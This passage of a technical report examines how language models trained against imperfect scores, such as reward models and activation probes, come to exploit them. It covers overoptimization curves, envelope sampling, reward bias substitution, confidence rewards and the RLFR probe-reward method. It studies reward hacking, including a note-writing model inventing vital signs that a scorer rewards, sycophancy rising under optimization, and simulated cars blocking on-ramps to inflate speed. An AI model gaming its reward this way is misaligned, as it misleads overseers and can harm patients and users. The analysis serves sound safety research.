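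How well a surrogate works depends on the disease as well as the drug. According to the Institute for Progress, progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, although the range of estimates from Molenberghs makes the colorectal result look less secure. Bone density became a qualified surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after more than a decade of work on existing trial data. A surrogate can be good enough for most drugs and still fail for one such as fluoride, which raised bone density but built abnormal bone and didn't prevent fractures.

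Margueritte and colleagues describe what must stay the same between old data and a new experiment. For each kind of prompt, the treatment must have the same effect on the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate in the same way. The mix of prompts must also be the same, or the developer must correct for the difference. For example, if training raises approval by 10 points on simple questions and lowers it by 10 on hard ones, the average effect is +4 points when 70% of questions are simple and −2 when 40% are.

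A new algorithm especially threatens the second requirement because it may raise the score in a different way. *RewardBench 2*, for example, used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 (R² = 0.76) with the quality of the chosen replies. It then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Accuracy still identified the weakest ones, but it made little difference among decent ones that started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse because they started from a different fine-tuned model, even though it came from the same base model as the policy's. A developer who had validated a score only by picking the best of several replies would have been far too confident about using it in reinforcement learning.

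The developer can test for this by leaving out one class of runs at a time. For example, they can fit the line without any of the weak-penalty runs, predict those runs' effects on approval from their score gains, and compare the predictions with what people said. The same test works for each algorithm, set of prompts and training time. Training time seems to deserve particular attention, since some of Wang and colleagues' short runs gave the opposite ranking to their long ones.

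The test has almost no power unless the classes overlap in how much they raise the score. Suppose six strong-penalty runs raise the score by 2 to 12 points, and six weak-penalty runs raise it by 20 on average. With a scatter of 3 points around the line, the margin of error for the predicted average is about 14 points, so even a very bad result would be consistent with the line. If both classes cover gains of 4 to 24 points, the margin falls to about 5. The developer can get this overlap by training longer under the strong penalty and saving early versions of the weak-penalty policies, as long as people judge those versions too.

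If one class fails, the developer can still use the line for the others, but the context of use has to exclude that class and any that nobody tried. For example, twelve successful runs with a frozen copy would provide little evidence about training on a live model's score.

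## Collecting judgments on the outputs that optimization favors

A study of many training runs can show that a score fails, but the developer has to pay for the runs first, and a line fitted to their results doesn't show which outputs the score gets wrong. Judgments of the starting model's ordinary outputs are much cheaper to collect, but few of them concern the outputs that training will make common. Developers can often do better by predicting which outputs training will favor and asking people to judge those.

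### How a rare error takes over

The ideal optimized policy, π_β, multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescales. Here β = 1/τ, so a larger β means more optimization pressure. Because the score has an exponential effect, a very rare reply with a high score becomes more likely than a common reply with a lower one when the pressure is strong enough.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this in a model with two kinds of output. Good outputs have a true value of 0 and a score of 0. Bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the score mistakenly gives them γ. If the starting model produces bad outputs with probability ε, the optimized policy produces them with probability:

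bad share = ε · e^(βγ) / (ε · e^(βγ) + 1 − ε)

If one output in a thousand is bad (ε = 0.001) and γ = 1, the bad share rises to 13% at β = 5, 52% at β = 7 and 96% at β = 10.

This score looks excellent on ordinary outputs. It is exactly right on 99.9% of them and wrong by 2 points on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. A sample of 500 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones, and the developer would need to judge about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five outputs from the policy at β = 7 would be enough for the same chance.

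Real models have many kinds of bad output. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that finding nearly all of K equally rare kinds takes on the order of (K/ε) · log K labels when outputs are sampled from the starting model, but only K · log K when they are chosen optimally. They assume that a label corrects the score only for the output that received it. A probe can generalize from one invented citation to others, so it should need fewer labels, but it still needs labels for some invented citations.

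### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing outputs for people to label, using the labels to correct the score, and only then training the starting model on the corrected score. They measure success by *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained directly on true approval. Both policies have the same β, and the comparison includes the penalty for leaving the starting model. Write h for true approval, r′ for the corrected score, and ρ for the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. Then:

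regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r′)

The last term is the variance of the corrected score's remaining errors on the kind of outputs that people labelled. The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability of an output to ρ's probability of the same output, across all outputs and all policies produced by training on r′, h, or any weighted average of the two.

In the example, suppose β = 10 and the developer labels ordinary outputs without finding a bad one, so the score stays the same. The variance of the errors is only 0.004. But the optimized policy produces bad outputs 957 times as often as the starting model, so C is 957 and the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. The bound is loose, since actual regret is 1.6, but it shows why a small error on the labelled outputs does not guarantee low regret if training can make other outputs hundreds of times more common.

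The developer can't calculate C exactly because h is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues choose ρ to minimize the largest value C could take over all rewards within a limited distance of the current score. The solution, called the *envelope*, takes the highest probability that training could give each output under any of those rewards and rescales these numbers so that they add up to one.

This turns out to be a reweighted version of the policy optimized for the current score. If that policy gives an output probability p, the envelope's probability is proportional to p times:

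weight = 1 / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−β · g))

Here g is the most that the score could underrate that output relative to the others under the assumptions. With β = 4 and g = 3, the exponential is almost zero and the weight is about 1/p. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities 95% and 5%, their weights are about 1.05 and 20, so the envelope draws them equally often. In practice, a developer can train a policy on the current score, sample outputs from it, and keep each with probability proportional to its weight.

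The weights matter because the score can be wrong in two ways. If it is too high for rare outputs, the optimized policy will produce many of them for people to label. But if it is too low for good, ordinary outputs, training will move the policy away from them, and the policy's samples may never reveal the error.

### Results on clinical notes and sycophancy

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits. Another model scored the notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The first model invented a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings for its note, and the scoring model gave the note full marks.

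Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes and had a language model rewrite the scoring instructions to fix the errors the labels revealed. They then trained the note-writing model on the corrected score for 128 updates. They did this with ordinary notes and with notes from the envelope, and repeated the comparison three times.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
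|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score rose in both cases. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and judged quality, so the experiment doesn't show what doctors would think of the notes. The 19.8% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7% to 42.2%, because one of the three repetitions produced 26 of the 38 bad notes. Both sets of labels led to instructions to check notes against the transcript, but the instructions based on envelope notes gave invented vital signs the lowest possible score, while those based on ordinary notes only capped or reduced the score.

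The second experiment more closely resembles human approval. A user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model chose between that answer and the correct one. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, but optimizing for the judge's score at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but 2.1% after the same number on envelope answers. The researchers calculated the optimized policies exactly from the formula instead of training them, so this experiment isolates the effect of choosing different outputs to label.

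The labels in that experiment came from verified facts. If human raters prefer agreement, as many seem to, having them label more of the agreeable replies won't correct the score. When the labels are human approval, envelope sampling needs raters who know the answer or can look it up.

A simpler method is to label samples from the optimized policy without reweighting them. After 64 updates in the clinical experiment, this left 1 note in 192 with three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary notes. The simpler method failed in a simulation where the score overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The optimized policy mostly produced the most overrated kind, so labeling its samples corrected the score for that kind but not for the others. A developer who uses this method should probably repeat it after each correction.

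The theory behind the envelope assumes that true approval lies within a limited distance of the current score, which usually can't be verified, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption may fail when the score is badly wrong about some unusual kind of reply, which is when a developer would most want the guarantee. In the clinical experiment, the researchers chose the limit on the range of errors so that the sampler would accept about 80% of notes. They allowed values from 2 to 256, although the score only runs from 0 to 1, so the limit served as a tuning parameter rather than an estimate of how wrong the score could be.

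### Why a fixed audit set can't show that a bias is gone

Suppose a developer learns from the labels that the score favors long replies, and corrects it. Developers usually check such a correction by testing the new score on a fixed set of judged replies, such as a public benchmark. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no such test can tell whether the bias was removed or replaced by another.

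They compare the policy trained on the original score with the policy trained on the corrected one. The main outcomes are:

| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | The correction worked | The correction helped but had a side effect |
| True reward falls | The correction went too far | One bias replaced another |

Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same audit set, score, correction and true reward but different starting models. Training leads to a different outcome in each case. Every statistic on the audit set is the same in all four, even if the audit includes the true reward of every reply, because the audit does not use the starting model.

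A simple version shows how this happens. Suppose the score adds a points for each unit of length, along with other terms, and all the features of replies are normally distributed. Removing the length term changes the optimized policy's average confidence by:

change in confidence = −β · a · Cov(length, confidence)

The covariance is between length and confidence in the starting model's replies. If the two are unrelated, the correction doesn't affect confidence. If the longer replies are longer because they hedge, the covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident, though the audit results are the same in both cases.

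Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar effect in real training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's expressed confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels. The penalty caused these changes, but shorter replies may also have hurt accuracy directly, by leaving less room to work out an answer.

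The proof assumes that the audit set is separate from the starting model, as benchmarks are. A developer could instead sample replies from the starting model and, in principle, predict the optimized policy by weighting each reply by exp(β · r). But in the rare-error example at β = 10, one output in a thousand would carry 96% of the weight, so any sample of practical size would predict the policy poorly.

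Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes by measuring, on the trained policies' own replies, how true reward and each suspected bias differ between the two policies. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of this evidence, although 12 reported that true reward had improved in the trained policy. The full test still covers only the biases that the developer has listed.

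### When a correlation breaks under optimization

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the outputs of a base policy, which here is the starting model. By their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys in ordinary traffic. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved faster, but the cars stuck on the ramps never finished their journeys.

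Requiring a correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, so training on the opposite of approval isn't hacking, even though it would reduce approval. The comparison with the base policy sets a clear threshold, because if training makes the policy worse, the developer would have done better not to train it. Earlier researchers looked for proxies that no amount of optimization could exploit and found that essentially only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify. A developer with an imperfect score therefore needs to know how far optimization can go before it does harm.

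Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/c) · [score gain / σ_score − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

Each σ is a standard deviation over the starting model's outputs. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's, taken over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. If the correlation is perfect, the last term disappears and the true gain matches the score gain. Otherwise, the score has to rise enough to make up for how far the policy has moved.

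To see the bound at work, add some variety to the rare-error example. Let outputs also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and let the score measure quality perfectly but still overrate the one bad output in a thousand. Bad outputs have the same mix of quality as the others, apart from the penalty of 1. Over ordinary outputs, the score's correlation with true value is 0.95. If quality is normally distributed, optimization raises it by 0.04β on average, and the share of bad outputs grows as before:

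| β | Bad share | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Gain the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.33 | 0.07 | none |
| 7 | 52% | 0.80 | −0.24 | none |
| 10 | 96% | 1.36 | −0.56 | none |

True value peaks near β = 3.8 and falls below its starting level at about 5.7. The bound stops guaranteeing a gain at about 4.5, so a developer who followed it would stop slightly after the peak but well before doing harm.

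However, the developer has to know the correlation to use the bound. If a sample of 500 judged outputs contains no bad ones, as happens 61% of the time, the score and the true value agree perfectly in the sample. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the bound seems to guarantee a gain at any β. The reliability of the bound therefore depends on how well the developer has searched for rare errors beforehand.

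Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their ideas on a language model, using a larger reward model in place of true human preference. The starting model scored 16.4 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. Training with the usual KL penalty, at its best strength, raised it to 16.8, and a chi-squared penalty did about as well.

### Overoptimization curves

The true-value column in the table is an *overoptimization curve*, which shows how true reward changes as optimization pressure increases. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known curves in early work on reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes. The gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting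 model, then declined.

Those curves didn't yield a clear rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one. For a policy with KL divergence of at most K, and a score learned from M comparisons, they prove that:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible replies, and p is the share of those replies that are relevant to any one prompt. The theory assumes that true reward is normally distributed. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization isn't guaranteed to add any gain and may exploit errors in the score. If p is 0.01, the logarithm is 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 with 100,000, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only 20%. Collecting more ordinary comparisons is therefore an expensive way to make stronger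 optimization safe.

The rule fitted the experiments very well, with an R² of 97% to 99%. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people. Developers would also find p hard to estimate, so the rule is more useful for judging how the limit changes with more data than for setting the limit.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three alternatives to a curve that rises and then falls: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. If the score's only error is the same constant added for every output, it still ranks outputs correctly and optimizing it does no harm. The arithmetic probe produced an immediate decline in one of its two runs. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward, show similar declines far from the starting model, according to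 the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

The decline can also come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions for 476 steps. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. Replies became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45. Training software often averages KL divergence over tokens, in which case the total for a whole reply would be much larger, so developers should be careful about adopting a KL limit from another study's curve.

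### A model's own confidence as the reward

Several groups have trained models to be more confident, on the theory that confident answers are more often right. This is the best-studied kind of internal score, and it comes from the live model. The studies measure correctness and not approval. They also compute confidence from the model's output probabilities, whereas a probe reads activations from earlier layers. One version of the reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply:

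r(x, y) = (1 / number of tokens) · log π_θ(y|x)

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such rewards mainly sharpen whatever the model already believed. A simplified case follows from the formula for the optimized policy. If the reward is the log-probability that the starting model gives to an answer, then:

π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + β)

Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At β = 4, these become 92%, 7% and 1%. Confidence rises whichever answer is right, but accuracy on that question rises from 50% to 92% if the first is right and falls from 30% to 7% if the second is right.

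He and colleagues found that performance rose and then collapsed with every reward of this kind they tried. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model. Changing the training settings did little to prevent it, though training on small datasets avoided it. He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a quick measure of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

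Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, examined what improved during the rise. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and tested it on 500 math problems, separating whether an answer was right from whether it was in the required format:

| Training step | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

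The paper lists the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. A grader that accepts only the required format would show a clear gain by step 20, although the model was no better at solving the problems then and was worse by step 40. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, had become less than half as common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a little extra confidence prevents indecision, but too much keeps the model from reconsidering wrong answers. Not every model declined, and one with extensive mathematics training kept improving.

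Confidence can also rise because replies get shorter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rewarding certainty progressively shortened replies in three models of different sizes, while the standard method used for comparison kept replies about the same length.

A probe trained on human judgments has more information about quality than the model's confidence alone provides. Optimizing against the probe may therefore raise human approval for longer before it starts to fall, at least if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model.

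### Measuring approval as pressure rises

Drug developers look for a dose that helps without doing too much harm, and the anemia trials showed that a higher target can be worse than a lower one. A model developer can look for the right amount of optimization against a feature score by saving versions of the policy throughout one long training run. People then compare each version with the starting model, again with about 1,070 comparisons per version for a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Six versions, spaced evenly by their distance from the starting model, would give a reasonable curve of how human preference changes with optimization.

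Approval changes little near its peak, so the exact peak is hard to locate, but a small error in locating it barely lowers approval. Trusting the best result too much is a bigger risk. If all six versions were equally good, the highest measured win rate would still exceed the true one by about 2 points on average, because the developer picked the highest of six noisy measurements. Collecting new comparisons for the chosen version removes this bias. People can also compare neighboring versions directly. If they prefer the earlier one, approval has already started to fall.

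The later versions are worth judging even if nobody would deploy them. Their replies contain the errors that optimization favors, so the judgments can also serve as labels for correcting the score. A corrected score will have a different curve, so the developer has to repeat the measurement.

The dose that maximizes average approval may still be too high. In the example with β, true value is greatest when about 4% of outputs are bad, roughly 40 times the original share. The average is higher there only because the other outputs have improved enough to compensate. That may be a good trade if the bad outputs are slightly clumsy replies, but if they are invented vital signs in a patient's record, the developer should stop much earlier, and should count the bad replies at each dose as well as measure the average win rate.

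## Choosing how the score enters training

How much a score can safely be optimized depends partly on how the developer uses it. The same probe can monitor a training run without affecting it or supply the whole reward, and an error that is harmless in monitoring can come to dominate the policy's behavior when the probe supplies the reward. The table lists the main options, from least influence on training to most.

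| Use of the score | What the score decides |
|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Nothing in training |
| Choosing among finished outputs | Which of several replies the user sees |
| Ranking pairs for preference training | Which existing replies the policy learns to favor |
| One factor in a reward | How strongly training reinforces new replies that also pass other checks |
| Sole reward | Which new replies training reinforces |
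| Loss differentiated through the activations | Which way the activations themselves move |

The order is approximate, because the amount of training matters too. Ten steps with the score as the sole reward may change a policy less than a long run of preference training. Even monitoring can have some influence. If a developer does 20 training runs and keeps the one with the best score, they have selected on the score, even though none of the runs trained on it.

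### Choosing and ranking existing replies

If a policy generates n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, no reply can become more than n times as likely as it was. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand is bad and the score overrates it, choosing the best of 32 replies raises the share of bad outputs to about 3%, whereas strong optimization raised it to 96%. However, the policy has to generate 32 replies for every one that a user reads.

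Preference training teaches the policy to favor high-scoring replies, so it needs to generate only one reply per prompt after training. The developer scores several replies to each prompt, marks the highest as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and trains the policy on these pairs. Unless the developer repeats the cycle, the new policy's own replies are never scored, so training is less likely to find replies that the score overrates. But many passes over the same pairs can raise a reply's probability far beyond the n-fold limit.

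Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. They prompted it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not, and they fitted linear probes to those labels, using 500 examples for each probe. The model then wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, they used the response with the lowest probe score as the preferred one and the response with the highest as the rejected one. For comparison, they also trained a policy on pairs ranked by the classifier.

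They then checked whether two kinds of probes could still detect toxicity in the trained policies: held-out probes, which had not been used in training, and new probes trained on each trained policy's activations.

| Ranking by | Toxic responses | Held-out probes (AUROC) | New probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

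Before training, 23% of responses were toxic, so all three methods seem to have helped. The probes reduced toxicity less than the classifier, but they left toxicity easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's rankings encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. That is doubtful, because in every case the model was trained only on pairs of texts, and the loss included neither the probes nor their scores. Training with the classifier may instead have removed the most obvious toxicity and left borderline responses that are harder for any probe to detect.

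These numbers come from one training run per method. Each toxicity rate is based on only 100 responses and has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the gap between 11% and 14% could easily be chance. The comparison also favored the classifier's policy, because the same classifier ranked the pairs for that policy and scored all the results. A developer who builds and tests a score with one set of raters gives it the same advantage.

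### RLFR: the score as one factor in a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can combine the score with other judgments by adding or multiplying them. Suppose a reply gets 0.9 from the probe and 1 for readability, but 0 for relevance. The average is 0.63, so training may still reinforce an irrelevant reply. The product is 0, so the high scores can't make up for the failure on relevance. Multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's had the same effect in the arithmetic experiment.

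Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used such a product in February 2026 to reduce hallucination, meaning false claims that a model states as fact. They call the method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. The true endpoint was factual accuracy, not approval, but RLFR is the most detailed public example of training on an internal score.

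To collect labels, the researchers had Gemma-3-12B-IT write about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out roughly 5 million claims, checked each twice with web search, and found 23% unsupported. Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

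The researchers used these labels to train four probes. One finds claims in the text, one predicts whether a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. Their AUROCs on held-out data were between 0.88 and 0.94. These probes are somewhat larger than the linear probes described so far and combine activations from many tokens.

During training, the policy wrote answers, the first two probes flagged suspicious claims, and the policy made 32 attempts to repair each one. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the activations for grading the repairs. The same original model also judged from the text whether each repair was readable and whether it said anything specific. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product of these two judgments and the probe's score, but the detailed rules are closer to a series of gates:

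- An unreadable or badly formatted repair gets −0.2.
- A vague repair gets 0, and so does one that mentions the grading or keeps the original claim.
- Any other repair gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.
- Retractions get at most about 0.65, and so do corrections that aren't specific enough.

The upper limit of 0.95 was meant to reduce noise, but it also removes any reward for pushing a score from 0.95 to 0.99, where a probe's errors may be hardest to notice. The lower reward for retractions matters because they are easier to write than corrections. By step 60, the policy correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 13% at the start, but it corrected fewer than 3%, down from 4%. An automatic adjustment then lowered the reward for retractions until corrections made up 60% of the total. By step 360, the policy corrected 17% and correctly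 retracted 36%. Without the adjustment, it might have kept retracting false claims without correcting them.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The best result used the probes after training as well. Whenever they flagged a claim, the trained policy wrote 32 repairs, the system inserted the best one into the answer, and the policy continued writing from there. Compared with the original model, this cut hallucinations by 58%. The reduction has three parts:

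| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy without repairs | 15.8 | 10 |
| With repairs inserted, counting new false claims only | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims that repairs resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations, 35 points, comes from how the inserted repairs affect the rest of the answer. After correcting itself, a model may make fewer new mistakes, and it avoids building on the original one. Much of this effect doesn't require training. The untrained model had 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same probes and inserted one repair for each flagged claim. The trained policy had 57% fewer with one repair, so training added about 26 points. A developer who deployed the trained policy without any probes would get only the 10-point reduction.

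These experiments also compare two of the options in the first table, and using the probes' scores as a reward worked much better than using them to select among attempts. A single repair by the untrained model succeeded 17% of the time. Selecting among 32 attempts with the probes raised this to 31%, and selecting among 256 raised it to 34%. Training on the probes' scores raised it to 52% with a single attempt. The probes were also clearly better than the original model's written ratings, which raised success to only 22% when used to select among 256 attempts. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used such written ratings as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more than before.

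However, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, using the same instructions. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probe learns to reward it, the policy learns to write it, and Gemini counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 labels by hand but don't report how many were wrong. The 58% is therefore best read as an improvement by Gemini's standards. The equivalent for approval would be to have the same raters label the data for the score and judge the trained policy, so the test would miss any bias they have.

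### Checks for side effects

The trained policy didn't reduce false claims by saying less. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. With repairs inserted, the average fell to about 59, too small a change to explain much of the 58%. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a 2-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The check closest to approval was a blind comparison in which Gemini saw answers from the original model and the trained policy, without repairs. It preferred the trained policy's answers in 508 of 999 pairs (50.9%, with a margin of error of about 3 points). Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that training did not damage style. The result also suggests that better accuracy may not bring more approval, because training had removed a tenth of the false claims and Gemini still showed no clear preference, even though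 its instructions mentioned accuracy.

The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model kept such claims 37% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did, because keeping a claim always earned a reward of 0, even when the claim was true. The paper gives this side effect little attention, though it appears in the full results. The researchers subtract the damage from the direct part of the reduction, which would otherwise be about 18 points instead of 13, but users who see the model withdraw a correct statement may mind more than that adjustment suggests.

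In about 3% of answers, a bad repair made the rest of the answer go wrong. In an answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail properly. It later wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model and training on answers that already contain repairs will solve this.

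The researchers also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained policy's own activations. When the two grading probes chose among 32 repairs, the success rate was 55.5% with activations from the frozen copy and 55.3% with the policy's. This is limited evidence, because a single repair from the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time, so even choosing at random would have lowered the rate by only about 3 points. The detection probes provide better evidence, since they caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained policy's, using each model's own activations. But training never rewarded the policy for changing the detection probes' outputs, so this result is weaker evidence about what happens to a probe that supplies the reward.

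### What the score cost

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every repair would have cost $344,064 in web-search fees alone. In a summary on Goodfire's website, they give a lower figure for the probes, about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. At the same price per search, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 repairs would cost roughly $58,000. Including this cost reduces the saving on a single run from about 90 times to less than six times. Later runs can reuse the labels, so the saving grows with each one. For an approval score, people would have to provide the labels, which would cost much more per label. However, Galatolo and Beloucif fitted their probes to 500 pairs, which suggests that a developer might need far fewer labels.

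### Later experiments with internal rewards

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, adapted RLFR to a different task and avoided the shared grader problem. They trained a model to write problems for other models to practice on. A programming puzzle counted as useful if the target model solved it in one, two or three of eight attempts, because the model learns little from easier or harder puzzles. Running those attempts for every new problem would have been slow, so the researchers ran them once on a large collection of problems and trained a probe to predict the outcome from a frozen copy's activations. Invalid problems received a fixed penalty, and valid ones received the probe's score.

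After training, the researchers ran the target models on the new problems and counted how many were useful. The share of useful puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a target model with 3 billion parameters and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. When the task was to plant bugs in real software, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though this was a single run. The final count did not use the probe, so a policy that had only learned to raise the probe's score would have shown no gain.

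But the policy also drifted toward writing problems on a single topic. A fixed probe gives the same reward for the hundredth problem of a kind as for the first, so nothing in the score discourages repetition. The researchers reduced the drift by training several probes and using the lowest of their scores as the reward:

reward = min(score_1, score_2, …)

A problem then has to satisfy every probe, so exploiting one probe's quirks doesn't help. The rate of useful problems was still 86% higher than the untrained model's. A policy trained for approval could drift toward one agreeable style in the same way. Pairwise comparisons might miss this, because a rater sees only one reply from each policy and can't tell that the policy's other replies sound the same.

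Wolf and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict whether training on it would work. A probe can classify old examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, which leaves the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce. They therefore measured the variance of the reward over the starting model's outputs before training. This takes little compute, and it fits Xie and colleagues' explanation of why their most accurate probe trained the worst policy. For approval, the developer should measure the variance among replies to the same prompt, since those are the ones training compares.

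Xie and colleagues report the clearest success in using an internal score as the sole reward. Training on their best probe's scores produced a better policy than training on a larger model's written verdicts, which took 10.7 times as long to compute. The probe's labels came from GPT-4o. The researchers checked 600 of GPT-4o's judgments in a related dataset by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by the importance of each criterion. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. Human approval probably depends more on these qualities than on hard requirements, so a model's labels would be a riskier substitute for people's when the target is approval.

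All of these experiments used a frozen copy and a fixed probe. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, did the opposite on both counts. They scored mathematical solutions from the policy's own activations and from its attention maps, which record how much each token draws on the others. A program checked whether the final answer was right, and the internal score was an added term:

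advantage = advantage from correctness + β · (score − average score in the group)

The group consists of several solutions to the same problem. β, which earlier meant the strength of optimization, here sets the weight of the internal score. The researchers kept retraining the scoring network on new solutions as training changed the policy's activations.

Adding the internal score raised the share of problems that a policy solved at least once in eight attempts by 2.9 points on average. The average accuracy of single attempts rose less, by 0.2 to 1.4 points in the main comparisons. The score's weight affected the results, but not smoothly. A weight of 0.3 did best overall, and results were worse at 0.5 on all three tests used to compare weights. Han and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight weakens the reward for being right. Some of the differences amount to very few problems, since one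 of those tests has only 30.

Retraining worked here because the program could label every new solution as right or wrong. Retraining an approval score would require new human judgments each time. Without them, the developer can only retrain the score on labels the score itself produced, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Differentiating through the activations

A developer can also add the score to the training loss and differentiate through it. Training then changes the activations directly to improve the score, even if the text stays the same.

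Wehner and Fritz tried this too. They trained Gemma-3-1B to imitate toxic comments, as might happen when a developer trains on unfiltered data, and added a penalty for activations that the probe associates with toxicity:

loss = usual language-modeling loss + λ · probability of toxicity according to the probe

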